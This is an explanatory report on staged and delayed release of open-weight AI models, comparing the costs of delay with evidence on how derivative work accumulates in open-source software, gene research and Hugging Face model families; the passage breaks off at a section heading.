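# Staged Release of Open-Weight AI Models and the Growth of Derivative Work

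## What open weights, derivatives and staged release are

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which customers use through the companies' servers without receiving the weights. A developer that intends to publish weights can start with a smaller version, a few chosen users or access over the internet, and release the full weights weeks or months later. A staged release is a planned sequence of such steps, with time between them to learn or prepare. A delayed release is any publication of weights some time after the model exists, with or without planned stages.

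There are two competing claims about delaying a model's release. The first is that work built on a released model compounds, so early release is worth more than late release. Yoon made a common version of this argument in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (2025), saying that each release builds on the last and that developers around the world keep improving a model they can freely download. The second claim is that delay improves safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers share more capable models once they have demonstrated safety, which makes sense only if waiting has some benefit.

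### What a downloaded copy allows

Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, one for each of its billions of parameters. A file of weights can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Developers usually publish the weights without the training data or the training code, which is why the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source".

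A person with hosted access sends requests to a model on the provider's server. The provider can log the requests, filter the answers, change the model or close the account. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but the altered model stays on their machines. A user who downloads a copy of the model controls all of this. Private data stays in-house, no rate limit applies, and nobody can retire the model at 60 days' notice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that the user can keep the same version for as long as they like and adapt it without restriction. They also point out that nobody else can see what the user does with it. That privacy is useful both to a hospital with patient records and to someone fine-tuning a model to write malware.

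Someone who downloads a model's weights may not have the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek's V3 model takes eight high-end graphics processors, which cost at least $256,000 before servers, though users can rent such machines by the hour. Companies, universities and governments can therefore run the largest open models well before a person with a laptop can, unless somebody makes the models smaller.

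### Derivatives

A derivative is a model made by changing the weights of another model, called the base model. One way to produce a derivative is to make the base model smaller.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. The methods that need less computing power adjust only a small set of added numbers, and AI Central reports that they can fit a general model to a specialised task in hours on a single processor. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory, usually with some loss of quality. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 810 gigabytes at its original 16 bits per weight and 405 at 8 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, for instance by averaging them, often with no further training.

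In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. The second model may come to behave much like the first, but if the developer used only the answers, the second model contains none of the first's weights and is not strictly a derivative of it. It can still be a derivative of a different model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into small versions by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs, so those versions are derivatives of Llama and Qwen.

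Withholding a model's weights prevents quantization, merging and any fine-tuning outside the provider's control. It does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers and so can begin as soon as the model is hosted. Providers' terms of service forbid competitors to distil their models, but RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an analyst firm's survey, attributes part of American developers' growing reluctance to publish weights to the fear that others will distil their models anyway.

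### Five ways to stage a release

Meta staged a release by model size in August 2026. The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reported that the company had announced Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that can run on a Mac or on a PC with one graphics card. Meta had distilled it from the larger Muse Spark, which stayed closed. OpenAI had used the same method with GPT-2 in 2019, when it held back the largest version for nine months. Releasing the small model lets outsiders build on it and lets the developer see early what they do with it. How far that experience applies to the large model is uncertain, because dangerous skills may appear only at the larger size.

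Staging by audience gives a small group access before everyone else. OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 for select partners only, under pressure from the US government, and opened it to the public after a federal testing centre had run more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Wider release need not follow. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model for selected organisations doing defensive security work, as Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Both models are closed and run on company servers, where access is easy to restrict. When a developer shares weights, each recipient holds a copy, and the developer has to trust all of them not to pass it on. Bengio and colleagues mention one workable form of staging by audience, which gives auditors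 full access before release.

Another method is to host the model first and release its weights later. The Beijing company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) observed that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that the full weights followed on 27 July. Such intervals are now routine. RedMonk puts them at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and frequently a hundred days or more for American ones, and judges that the reasons are more often commercial than they used to be. The length of a delay is therefore poor evidence of how much safety work was done. A model's behaviour while hosted can also be misleading, because the provider's filters are not part of the weights.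 For that reason, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, described in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), treats hosting and weight release separately. Permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights, and DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its hosted service switched off.

A developer can also stage releases by generation, keeping its newest model closed and opening older ones once their successors have overtaken them. Muse Spark comes close to this approach. Meta launched it closed in the spring of 2026 and later promised to open it, but had not done so when RedMonk checked at the start of September. An older model usually has rivals by the time its weights come out, so releasing it adds less danger, but fewer people will want to build on it.

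Staging by capability means publishing a version of a model with some dangerous skills reduced. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training, offered the model through its own servers on 23 October 2026, and released the weights for download in early November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published version scored 81.0 per cent and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent. Nobody had independently verified these figures when The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported them. The reduction was modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a limit that rises whenever another developer's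 model extends that frontier.

### Why publication is final, and what waiting is worth

Each of these methods delays a step that the developer cannot reverse. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can still tighten filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down after launch, but loses all of these options once the weights are published. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the result "a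 persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A developer that waits today can still publish next month, while one that publishes today cannot withhold next month. Economists call the right to make an irreversible choice later a real option, and it has a value that one can calculate. Take invented numbers. A model will do 100 units of good if it turns out harmless and 200 units of net damage if it turns out dangerous, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 20 per cent. Publishing at once is worth

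$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 40.$$

Suppose instead that six months of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. The developer would then publish only if the model were harmless, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting is much better, and would remain better until the delay destroyed half of the benefit.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If they catch a share *d* of them and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 32 + 40*d*, which beats immediate publication only when *d* is above one fifth. If they catch nothing, the developer publishes the same model six months late and is 8 units worse off. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in that time and would act on it, or if other people use the time to protect themselves.

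*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the ordinary product releases of AI companies. In its model, a firm can issue a cheap patch that is easy to reverse or make a more expensive pivot that is harder to reverse. Under the best policy, the firm patches often, pivots rarely and has quiet spells when it does neither. The paper does not cover open weights, whose release is a more extreme case than a pivot because it cannot be reversed at any price.

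### Marginal risk

The calculation above assumes that withholding the model prevents the 200 units of damage. It may not, if the people who would do the damage can get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a harmful task. If 50 would succeed with search engines and existing models, and 53 would succeed once the new model is available, the marginal risk of publishing it is 3 successes, even if all 53 used the new model.

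How much an open-weight release seems to add depends on the baseline. Zhang recounts that before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested it on practical biological knowledge that could help with weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models performed comparably. The release looks like a small addition to what those open models already offered, but compared with the closed model, it looks like it made nearly the same skill available where nobody can monitor its use.

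Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increments add up. If ten successive releases each add 3 successes to the example, the total goes from 50 to 80, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little. A model's marginal risk also depends on when it is released. The same file that adds 3 successes in March may add none in June if someone else has published a substitute by then, so a delay can lower a model's marginal risk without making anyone safer.

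### Accumulation and compounding

The loss from delaying a release depends on whether derivatives only accumulate or also compound. Accumulation is growth, at any speed, in the total number or value of derivatives. Compounding is accumulation in which earlier derivatives make later ones better, or faster or cheaper to produce.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contains a formula that shows the case without compounding. Leaving out harms and two other cost terms, the value of a release after a waiting period of τ years is

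$$\frac{b_P}{\rho}\left(1-e^{-\rho\tau}\right) + e^{-\rho\tau}\,\frac{b_G}{\rho} - K_P\tau,$$

where *b*<sub>P</sub> is the yearly benefit before general release, *b*<sub>G</sub> the yearly benefit after it, ρ the rate at which society discounts the future and *K*<sub>P</sub> a yearly cost of delay. The benefits are steady flows. A year of waiting therefore costs roughly one year's difference between them, plus *K*<sub>P</sub>, and the loss per year never grows as long as the later flow is the larger one.

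Suppose the benefit grows by 5 per cent a year from the day of release, because each derivative helps with the next, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. With *b*<sub>P</sub> and *K*<sub>P</sub> set to zero for simplicity, the release is worth *b*<sub>G</sub>/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times the first year's benefit. Waiting then loses about twice *b*<sub>G</sub> a year at first, compared with *b*<sub>G</sub> without growth. The loss doubles only if growth starts when this particular model comes out. If the growth comes from general know-how, such as training recipes, data sets and software that work equally well on other base models, it continues during the wait and the later release still benefits from it. A delay then reduces the value of the release much less, even though progress in the field as a whole is compounding.

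Comparing two similar base models published six months apart would partly test whether derivative work compounds. If each model gains 100 derivatives a month, the earlier one leads by 600 after one year and still by 600 after two. If each instead starts with 100 derivatives and the total grows by 10 per cent a month, the lead is about 137 after one year and 429 after two. A widening lead would only suggest compounding, because a model can also attract more developers each month as it becomes better known. Stronger evidence would be that developers who start from an earlier derivative, or use tools made for one, reach a given quality with less time and computing power than developers who start from the base model. Evidence that early models attract more derivatives would not be enough, because a model that is superseded within a year loses half its useful life to a six-month delay, whether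 or not derivative work compounds.

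## How reuse grows in open-source software, and what a delay does to it

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. Programmers have built on each other's published code for decades, and the systems that store it record who changed what and when, so researchers can study a much longer history of reuse than open-weight models have. Over that history, open-source software has grown very fast and programmers have reused a great deal of code. To show that reuse compounds, researchers would also need evidence that it caused the growth, and that evidence is much weaker.

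### The total amount of code

Deshpande and Riehle found in *The Total Growth of Open Source* (2008) that open-source code was doubling about every 14 months, or growing by about 81 per cent a year. They took 5,122 popular projects from Ohloh, a firm that collected data on public code, and counted the lines that developers added and removed between January 1995 and December 2006. Pasting in an existing library can add thousands of lines without any new work, so they repeated the count without contributions longer than 3,060 lines. The amount of code doubled every 12.5 months in the full count and every 14.9 months in the second, while the number of projects doubled every 13.9 months.

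The choice of projects probably exaggerates this growth. Deshpande and Riehle ranked projects by how many websites linked to them, so their sample includes successful newcomers from 2005 but leaves out projects that were popular in 1998 and forgotten by 2007. The sample therefore undercounts open-source work in the early years. They mention that many packages from a 1998 edition of Debian, a large collection of free software, no longer attracted enough interest to be included.

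Even an accurate doubling time would not show compounding. Deshpande and Riehle report that the number of contributions per week rose exponentially while their average size barely changed. In the earlier research they cite, individual projects mostly grew linearly or quadratically. So the total rose because there were more projects and more contributions, which would also happen if more people joined and each worked at the old pace. Counting lines of code is also a poor way to detect compounding, because a programmer who saves a month by using an existing library writes fewer lines.

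In a later count from the same source, the exponential growth did not last. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (Dorner, Capraro and colleagues, 2020) covered 172,833 projects from 1991 to 2020. Lines added, commits (the individual changes that developers record) and active contributors all rose exponentially until about 2009, peaked in 2013 and then fell. Developers added 184 million lines in April 2013, but by the end of 2020 the monthly figure was back at its 2005 level. Because these are monthly additions, the total amount of code kept growing after 2013, but more slowly.

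Dorner and colleagues are unsure how far to trust their data. The database had no activity records for 181,846 of the 355,111 projects it listed, and the number of new projects dropped sharply in 2011, which they could not explain. Their filter for extreme values also removed the largest projects, including Linux. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) reached a different result using Software Heritage, an archive of tens of millions of projects. After removing exact copies, it found that original commits doubled every 30 months and original files every 22 months, which is roughly 32 and 46 per cent growth a year. The archive stores everything that is public, including personal websites and example code. Both results could be right if small personal projects have multiplied while larger collaborative ones have levelled off, which Dorner and colleagues suggest as one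 explanation.

### The Linux kernel

A single project is a closer parallel to a single base model. In 2000 Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They expected it to be slowing down, because earlier studies of commercial software had found that large programs become harder to extend. The kernel had instead grown from about 165,000 lines in March 1994 to more than two million in January 2000. Without comments and blank lines, its size closely followed

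$$Y = 0.21X^2 + 252X + 90{,}055,$$

where *X* is the number of days since version 1.0 and *Y* the number of lines. On this curve, developers were adding 252 lines a day at the start and about 1,020 a day five years later. The kernel was also much larger by then, so growth as a share of its size fell from about 0.28 per cent a day to 0.08 per cent. Exponential growth would have kept that share constant.

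Over 60 per cent of the code consisted of drivers, which translate general requests into commands for a particular device, such as a network card. Drivers are largely independent of each other, so the author of a new one relies on the kernel's small core but gets little help from the thousands of lines others wrote for different cards. New drivers accumulate on this shared base in the same way whether ten or a hundred already exist.

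Linux's growth may have indirectly led to more growth, because supporting more devices makes Linux useful to more people, some of whom contribute code. Godfrey and Tu connect the fastest growth with the system's rising popularity, which led outside companies such as IBM to contribute code for their own hardware, in IBM's case its mainframes. They also warn that the kernel's total size overstates how much code anyone uses, since old drivers stay in the kernel and a working copy contains only 15 to 50 per cent of the source files. Linux's growth was also unusual. Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied a larger set of free software, including other operating-system kernels, and found that many systems grew linearly and only exceptional ones grew faster than that.

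### Packages built on packages

Better evidence of compounding comes from packages, reusable pieces of software that other programs call on. A program depends on a package if it needs that package to run, and the package may depend on others. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, mapped these dependencies among more than 830,000 packages in the public registries of seven programming languages and platforms.

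Packages in npm, the registry for JavaScript, often depended on long chains of other packages. The median package with any dependencies named two others directly but relied on at least 21 once indirect dependencies were counted. More than half of the packages that used others but were not used by any had at least five layers of dependencies beneath them. A package named co had 2,507 direct users and 51,497 indirect ones. Later work here clearly rests on earlier derivative work, since the author of the top layer doesn't need to write the layers underneath.

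The growth curves are little help in estimating how much time this saves, because deep reuse did not reliably come with accelerating growth in these figures. The number of packages grew exponentially in npm and in CRAN, the registry for the statistical language R. It grew linearly in Cargo, the registry for the language Rust, although Cargo's dependency chains were even deeper than npm's. Cargo was less than three years old, however, so its growth might have accelerated later.

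Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, came closer to testing compounding. They searched the code in 15 years of posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for the names of libraries. They counted a library as new when it first appeared in a post, and a pair of libraries as new when the two first appeared together. In all 12 programming languages they studied, the number of new libraries per post fell over time, while new pairs kept appearing at a nearly constant rate.

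A constant rate is lower than one might expect, because untried combinations multiply much faster than libraries do. Ten libraries can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Yet programmers did not try new combinations at a higher rate per post. Their time and the number of problems they needed to solve may have limited them more than the supply of libraries did. This pattern looks like steady accumulation, but Mészáros and Wachs counted novelty per post, and their result does not show whether innovation sped up per year or whether later combinations were more valuable.

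In the same data, people with one to ten earlier posts in a language were about four times as likely to use a new library as people with 101 to 1,000, and about three times as likely to use a new pair. The pattern held when Mészáros and Wachs counted only the novelties that many others later adopted. A release that starts with a few established experts could therefore miss much of the experimentation that a public release would bring, even if the experts are better judges of risk.

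### A few projects account for most of the use

Reuse is very uneven. Other packages depended on fewer than 30 per cent of the packages that Decan and colleagues mapped. Among these, a small minority (from 6 per cent in npm to 17 per cent in Microsoft's NuGet) accounted for more than 80 per cent of all dependencies. The inequality was rising in all seven registries. On Stack Overflow, 7 per cent of the Python libraries accounted for 90 per cent of the imports.

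*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimates that value in dollars. It combines records of the open-source code inside companies' products with records of the code on companies' websites. As The Decoder explains, the supply value is what it would cost to rewrite all the widely used packages once, $4.15 billion. The demand value is what it would cost if every company that uses a package had to write it for itself, $8.8 trillion. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a summary of the study, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand value. This measure is generous, because many companies would buy a substitute, share the cost or do without.

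About 3,000 programmers, or 5 per cent of the developers, created 96 per cent of the demand value, according to summaries of the study and its abstract, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). The average developer in this group therefore created about 450 times as much value as the average developer outside it. Code in one language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion of the total, according to Heise's *Harvard study*.

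These numbers measure use at one point in time, so they don't show whether the same code would have been less useful if it had appeared a year later. They do imply that delaying a typical package by six months would inconvenience almost nobody, while delaying one of the few that tens of thousands of others rely on would hold up a great deal of work. The publisher may not know in advance which kind of package it has.

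Concentration is also risky. In March 2016, left-pad's developer removed the tiny package from npm, and more than 5,000 packages that relied on it directly or indirectly stopped working. Some maintainers of those packages had not known about the dependency.

### Forks and abandoned projects

A fork is a copy of a project that somebody can develop separately. It is the closest thing in software to a derivative of a model, but it has a large advantage because its owner can offer changes back to the original project through a pull request. If the project's maintainers accept a change, everyone who later builds on the original gets it, so improvements can compound fully.

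Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how often forks become active projects of their own. They took 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed collections that were not software, and gathered 2.9 million forks of the rest. Only 3,820 forks, or about one in 760, had at least 100 changes of their own, at least ten users who had marked them as favourites, and some activity in the past year. The others were mostly idle copies or temporary ones made to send in a single change.

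Maintainers of the original projects accepted 90 per cent of the pull requests that the active forks sent them, but only 6.92 per cent of the changes in those forks appeared in a pull request. Rejection was therefore not the main obstacle, and 65 per cent of rejections were due to procedure, policy or somebody else having made the change first. Much of the unsent work was probably useful only to the fork. Zhu and colleagues screened half a million of these changes for ones that would benefit another project and fit its rules, and found 12,284 matches between a change and a project that lacked it.

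Improvements often flow back to the original project in open source, but only a small share come from active forks. The maintainers of the 977 original projects with active forks merged 3.0 million pull requests, and about a twentieth of them came from those forks. Most shared improvement goes through the main project and the temporary copies that the study left out. Active forks mostly accumulate work separately from the original.

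Corrections also spread poorly between forks. Zhu and colleagues examined 153 cases in which one member of a family of forks had a security-related change that another lacked, and judged that 83 of the projects without it were probably still vulnerable. They built working attacks for 35. In one well-known case, programmers found a serious flaw in a family of Rust packages for unpacking archive files. A maintained fork had a fix, but the most widely used fork, tokio-tar, was no longer maintained, so its users had to learn about the flaw and switch to another package.

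Open-source projects are often abandoned. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites one study in which over half of 1,127 projects had become inactive within four years, and another in which maintainers had abandoned 15 per cent of widely used npm packages within six years. Most projects that depended on an abandoned package never removed or replaced it, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024). Anyone can download a copy of an abandoned project and continue the work, but few people do. The failed projects in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) had a median of 400 forks, and developers seldom used one to carry on the work.

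### Licences with a delay built in

Some software companies plan from the start to delay open-source release. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, anyone may read, copy and modify the code but may use it in a live product only in ways the company allows. Each version becomes open source on a fixed date, at most four years after publication. The Functional Source License, which the software company Sentry introduced in 2023, shortens the wait to two years and until then allows any use except competing with the publisher.

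The delay applies to each version separately, so it never ends for a product still under development. If a company publishes new versions every few months under a four-year term, its latest four years of work are always restricted. Decan and colleagues found that in most registries a package release was more likely than not to be out of date within two months. At that pace, the newest fully open version of a product would be about two dozen releases behind the current one. Users of that version would also lack recent security fixes unless the company published them separately.

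This is a milder restriction than withholding a model's weights, because outsiders can study the code, test it and suggest changes from the first day, and wait only for the right to use it as they like. But if over half of projects go inactive within four years, some code will become free only after most of the interest in it has gone. Commercial products with paying customers probably last longer than the average project.

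In January 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a survey called *Delayed Open Source Publication*. The practice it describes is old. For years, new versions of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, came out first under a licence that restricted commercial distribution and moved to an open one about a year later. Companies use such delays mainly to keep competitors from selling their work while it is new.

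The survey describes cases and motives but does not compare projects under delayed licences with similar projects that opened at once. Estimating lost contributions would require that comparison. It would also require separating the effect of the delay from the effect of the company's reasons for choosing it, since a firm worried about competitors may already be discouraging outside contributors.

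A delay might drive away few outside contributors if a project's owner already does most of the work. HashiCorp moved Terraform, a tool for setting up computer systems in the cloud, to the Business Source License in August 2023. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, found that HashiCorp's own employees had made almost all of the contributions before the change. A delay can still affect people who build products around the tool without changing its code, but Foster's count of commits would not include them.

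### When a restriction moves the work elsewhere

Some Terraform users did not wait four years. A group of companies and developers forked the last open version as OpenTofu and placed it under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared projects. Developers continued to work on an open version there.

Redis, a widely used database, went through a similar change in 2024. Foster notes that OpenTofu's contributors were mostly new, whereas the developers who started Valkey, the fork of Redis, had already been major contributors to Redis while working for other companies. Redis is therefore the clearer example of a restriction that moved derivative work elsewhere, while the Terraform change drew new people into work that HashiCorp had previously done almost alone. Foster also found that contributors to both forks, and to OpenSearch, a fork of the search software Elasticsearch, came from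 a wider range of organisations than contributors to the originals.

The restrictions may have done harm despite the forks. Users had to choose, often at short notice, between accepting new terms and switching to an unfamiliar project, and some had to migrate their systems. Earlier research that Foster reviews found little or no contact between such forks and their originals, so two teams may solve the same problem separately. Nobody knows how much work the project would have attracted if it had not split, and it can't be determined by counting later commits to both projects.

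Successful forks are also rare. Foster counts about 18 projects that companies moved from open-source to more restrictive licences after 2018, but only five sustained forks, all of which followed decisions by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. A fork needs enough people who care about the software and can pay for its upkeep. Where those people exist, a restriction tends to transfer control away from the company. Elsewhere, it may stop outside development or leave users to accept the new terms.

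The companies seem to have gained little from relicensing. Foster cites a RedMonk analysis that found no sign of better financial results afterwards, and Elastic added an open-source licence again in August 2024.

All of these forks began from code that was already open. A company that changes its licence cannot withdraw the permission it gave for earlier versions, so the developers of OpenTofu and Valkey lost no past work. If a developer delays the release of a new AI model, outsiders have no earlier copy of that model to build on. They can keep working with its open predecessor or a rival's model. These less exact substitutes may serve their purposes nearly as well, but work that depends on the withheld model's particular strengths has to wait.

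### Genes and laboratory mice

Software history offers few cases in which some work was open and similar work was restricted for reasons unrelated to its promise, but biology has a good one. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. The public project released its results freely. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research but restricted redistribution and required companies to negotiate a licence. Its protection for each gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, which had happened for all of them by 2003.

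The economist Heidi Williams used this overlap in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared the genes that Celera had held for a time with genes that the public project had sequenced over the same period and that looked similar beforehand. She counted scientific publications on how each gene affects health and checked whether a diagnostic test for it had reached the market. She also followed individual genes over time to see whether research picked up when Celera's terms ended. Using both methods, she estimated that the restriction reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

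Research on the Celera genes increased after they became free, but they were still behind in 2009. The delay had lasted two years at most, and the last restriction had ended at least six years earlier. One explanation is that early findings attract further research, so genes with a head start keep it. If so, research compounds, which makes delays more harmful.

Scientists may also have moved to other genes. Suppose that two equal groups of genes would have produced 10 papers each, and the restriction shifts one paper from the restricted group to the free one. The restricted genes then have 9 papers and the others 11, or 18 per cent fewer for the restricted genes, although the total number of papers is unchanged. Williams's comparison of particular genes therefore cannot fully separate lost research from relocated research. A comparison of an early and a late base model would have the same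 problem.

The effect of a restriction also depends on its terms. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared human genes in successful patent applications with those in unsuccessful ones, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. It found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research, perhaps because patent holders rarely enforced their rights against scientists or because licences were easy to get. A finding about Celera's contracts therefore does not extend to every form of control.

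Engineered mice provide a test of the opposite change, from restricted to open access. DuPont controlled two techniques for producing mice with particular genetic changes, including mice prone to cancer. Its terms made it hard for academics to share the animals and gave the company claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed most of these obstacles for academic research. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) tracked citations to the papers that first described each mouse. To account for the general growth of the field, they compared them with citations to papers on laboratory mice that DuPont's terms had never covered.

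Research using the newly accessible mice increased relative to research using the other mice. Much of the increase came from scientists who had not worked with those mice before, and they took the research in more varied directions. These newcomers resemble the beginners on Stack Overflow who more often tried new libraries. The creation of new mice did not fall, as it might have if weaker control discouraged inventors. The study measures what changed when access became easier, so we cannot tell from it whether research using the affected mice ever made up for the years under restriction.

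### Differences between software and model weights

Programmers can read code, so they can find a faulty line, change it and send the correction to others as a short piece of text, which a maintainer can check before accepting. Two people who have worked on different parts of a program can usually combine their changes. Fine-tuning may alter billions of numbers in a model at once, and a reviewer can't look up what any of them means. Developers can merge models that come from the same base, but the changes may interfere with each other, so they have to test whether each skill survived. Small add-on files of trained numbers are easier to share and remove, but they too work only with the base model they were trained for.

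Open-weight models also have no routine equivalent of the pull request. A company that has published a base model does not normally build the weights of outside derivatives into its next version, though it may copy a good idea or train on a data set made by outsiders. The Linux kernel of 2000 still contained much of the work that volunteers had done on earlier versions, whereas a new base model trained from scratch contains none of the weights of its predecessors' derivatives.

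Open-weight models are also replaced quickly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor little more than three months after those of K3. Software packages go out of date quickly too, but a new version is usually an edited copy of the old one, and programs that relied on the old version often need only small changes. Developers who want their fine-tuned model on a new base have to train it again, though with good data and a working recipe this may take only hours.

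These differences have opposite effects on the harm a delay does. If derivatives seldom feed into each other or into the next base model, a delay interrupts less compounding than it would in software. But even a short delay takes up much of a base model's useful life, and much less of the life of a package that people will still be using in ten years. Data sets, training methods and tools, which developers carry from one base model to the next, behave more like open-source code, and a delay harms them less as long as another capable model is available.

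The genome result needs the most caution. Scientists who had passed over a gene that Celera held until 2003 could still return to it in 2009, because the gene had not changed. Developers have little reason to return to a base model released a year late if a better one is free to download by then. The delay could therefore permanently reduce derivative work on that model by more than 20 to 30 per cent, while barely reducing derivative work across the field.

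## How derivatives of open-weight models accumulate

Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of AI models, and many developers who upload a model there name the one they started from. Researchers have used these entries to map families of models. There are clearly a great many derivatives, but there is less evidence that they build on one another, because most fine-tuned models have no recorded fine-tuned descendants and developers soon move to a newer base.

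### One family over five generations

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. At the time of the snapshot, the family consisted of IBM's base model and 146 derivatives, spanning five generations. Five fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies were made directly from the base model. None of these quantized copies had derivatives of their own. The remaining 128 derivatives all descended from two of the five fine-tuned models, and mostly from one of them.

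One developer might fine-tune an open-weight base model to follow instructions, a second might train that version further on medical questions, and a third might quantize the result so that it fits on a laptop. The third developer benefits from the earlier training without repeating it. If people often build on each other's models, derivative work can compound.

The Granite family contains no merges, but other families contain many. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) took 143 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B from a public leaderboard, of which 81 were merges and 62 were fine-tuned from a single parent. A merge can combine a derivative that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese, and someone else can then fine-tune the result. Merging takes little compute and can raise test scores, which is probably why it was so popular among people competing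 on a leaderboard. Across Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than the other ways of making a derivative.

### How researchers recover the family links

Laufer and colleagues collected Hugging Face's records for 1.86 million models, along with the model cards, where developers describe their work. A tag in a derivative's record gives its parent model and the type of derivative, such as an adapter, a small file of trained numbers that works on top of a base model. A link between two models appears only if the developer, or the software the developer used, declared it, because the team did not compare the models' weights.

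Model families look smaller and shallower than they are. If a developer fine-tunes Llama but leaves out the tag naming it as the base model, the new model appears unrelated. When a company trains several sizes of a model separately, such as the Qwen 1.5 versions with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters, each size usually counts as a separate family. Companies that adapt a model for internal use may never upload the result.

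Other faults inflate the counts of derivatives. One training run can produce several uploads, one for each saved stage, and different people upload near-identical quantized copies of the same model. Many uploads are also automatic. About 30 per cent of derivatives have a model card with wording such as "automatically generated", and a third of all models have no card. Dates for early models are also unreliable, because Hugging Face began recording them in March 2022 and gave all older models the same date.

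### Wide families with few long chains

Most model families in the data are wide and shallow, because many developers adapt the same popular model and far fewer adapt each other's versions. Some chains of derivatives, however, are nearly 40 generations long.

Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Based on these counts, roughly 21 per cent of recorded fine-tuned models came from a parent that was itself fine-tuned, and roughly 6 per cent also had a fine-tuned grandparent. The share of fine-tuned models that have fine-tuned children is at most 21 per cent and probably much lower, because popular parents have many children.

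Most fine-tuning starts from a few parent models. Nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tuned models share a parent, as many as there would be if all the fine-tuned models were split equally among about 150 parents. Among models whose parent was itself fine-tuned, the equivalent number of parents is only about 70.

Many of those 70 or so are probably the base developers' own products. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-7B together with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, its own version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Tamura and colleagues found that the Instruct version had more family links than any other model in the family. In the records, an outsider who fine-tunes the Instruct version is building on a derivative, but Alibaba made it before anyone outside had the weights. The 21 per cent therefore overstates how often outsiders build on other outsiders' work. Long chains were much more common among packages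 in npm, the JavaScript registry.

### What changes from parent to child

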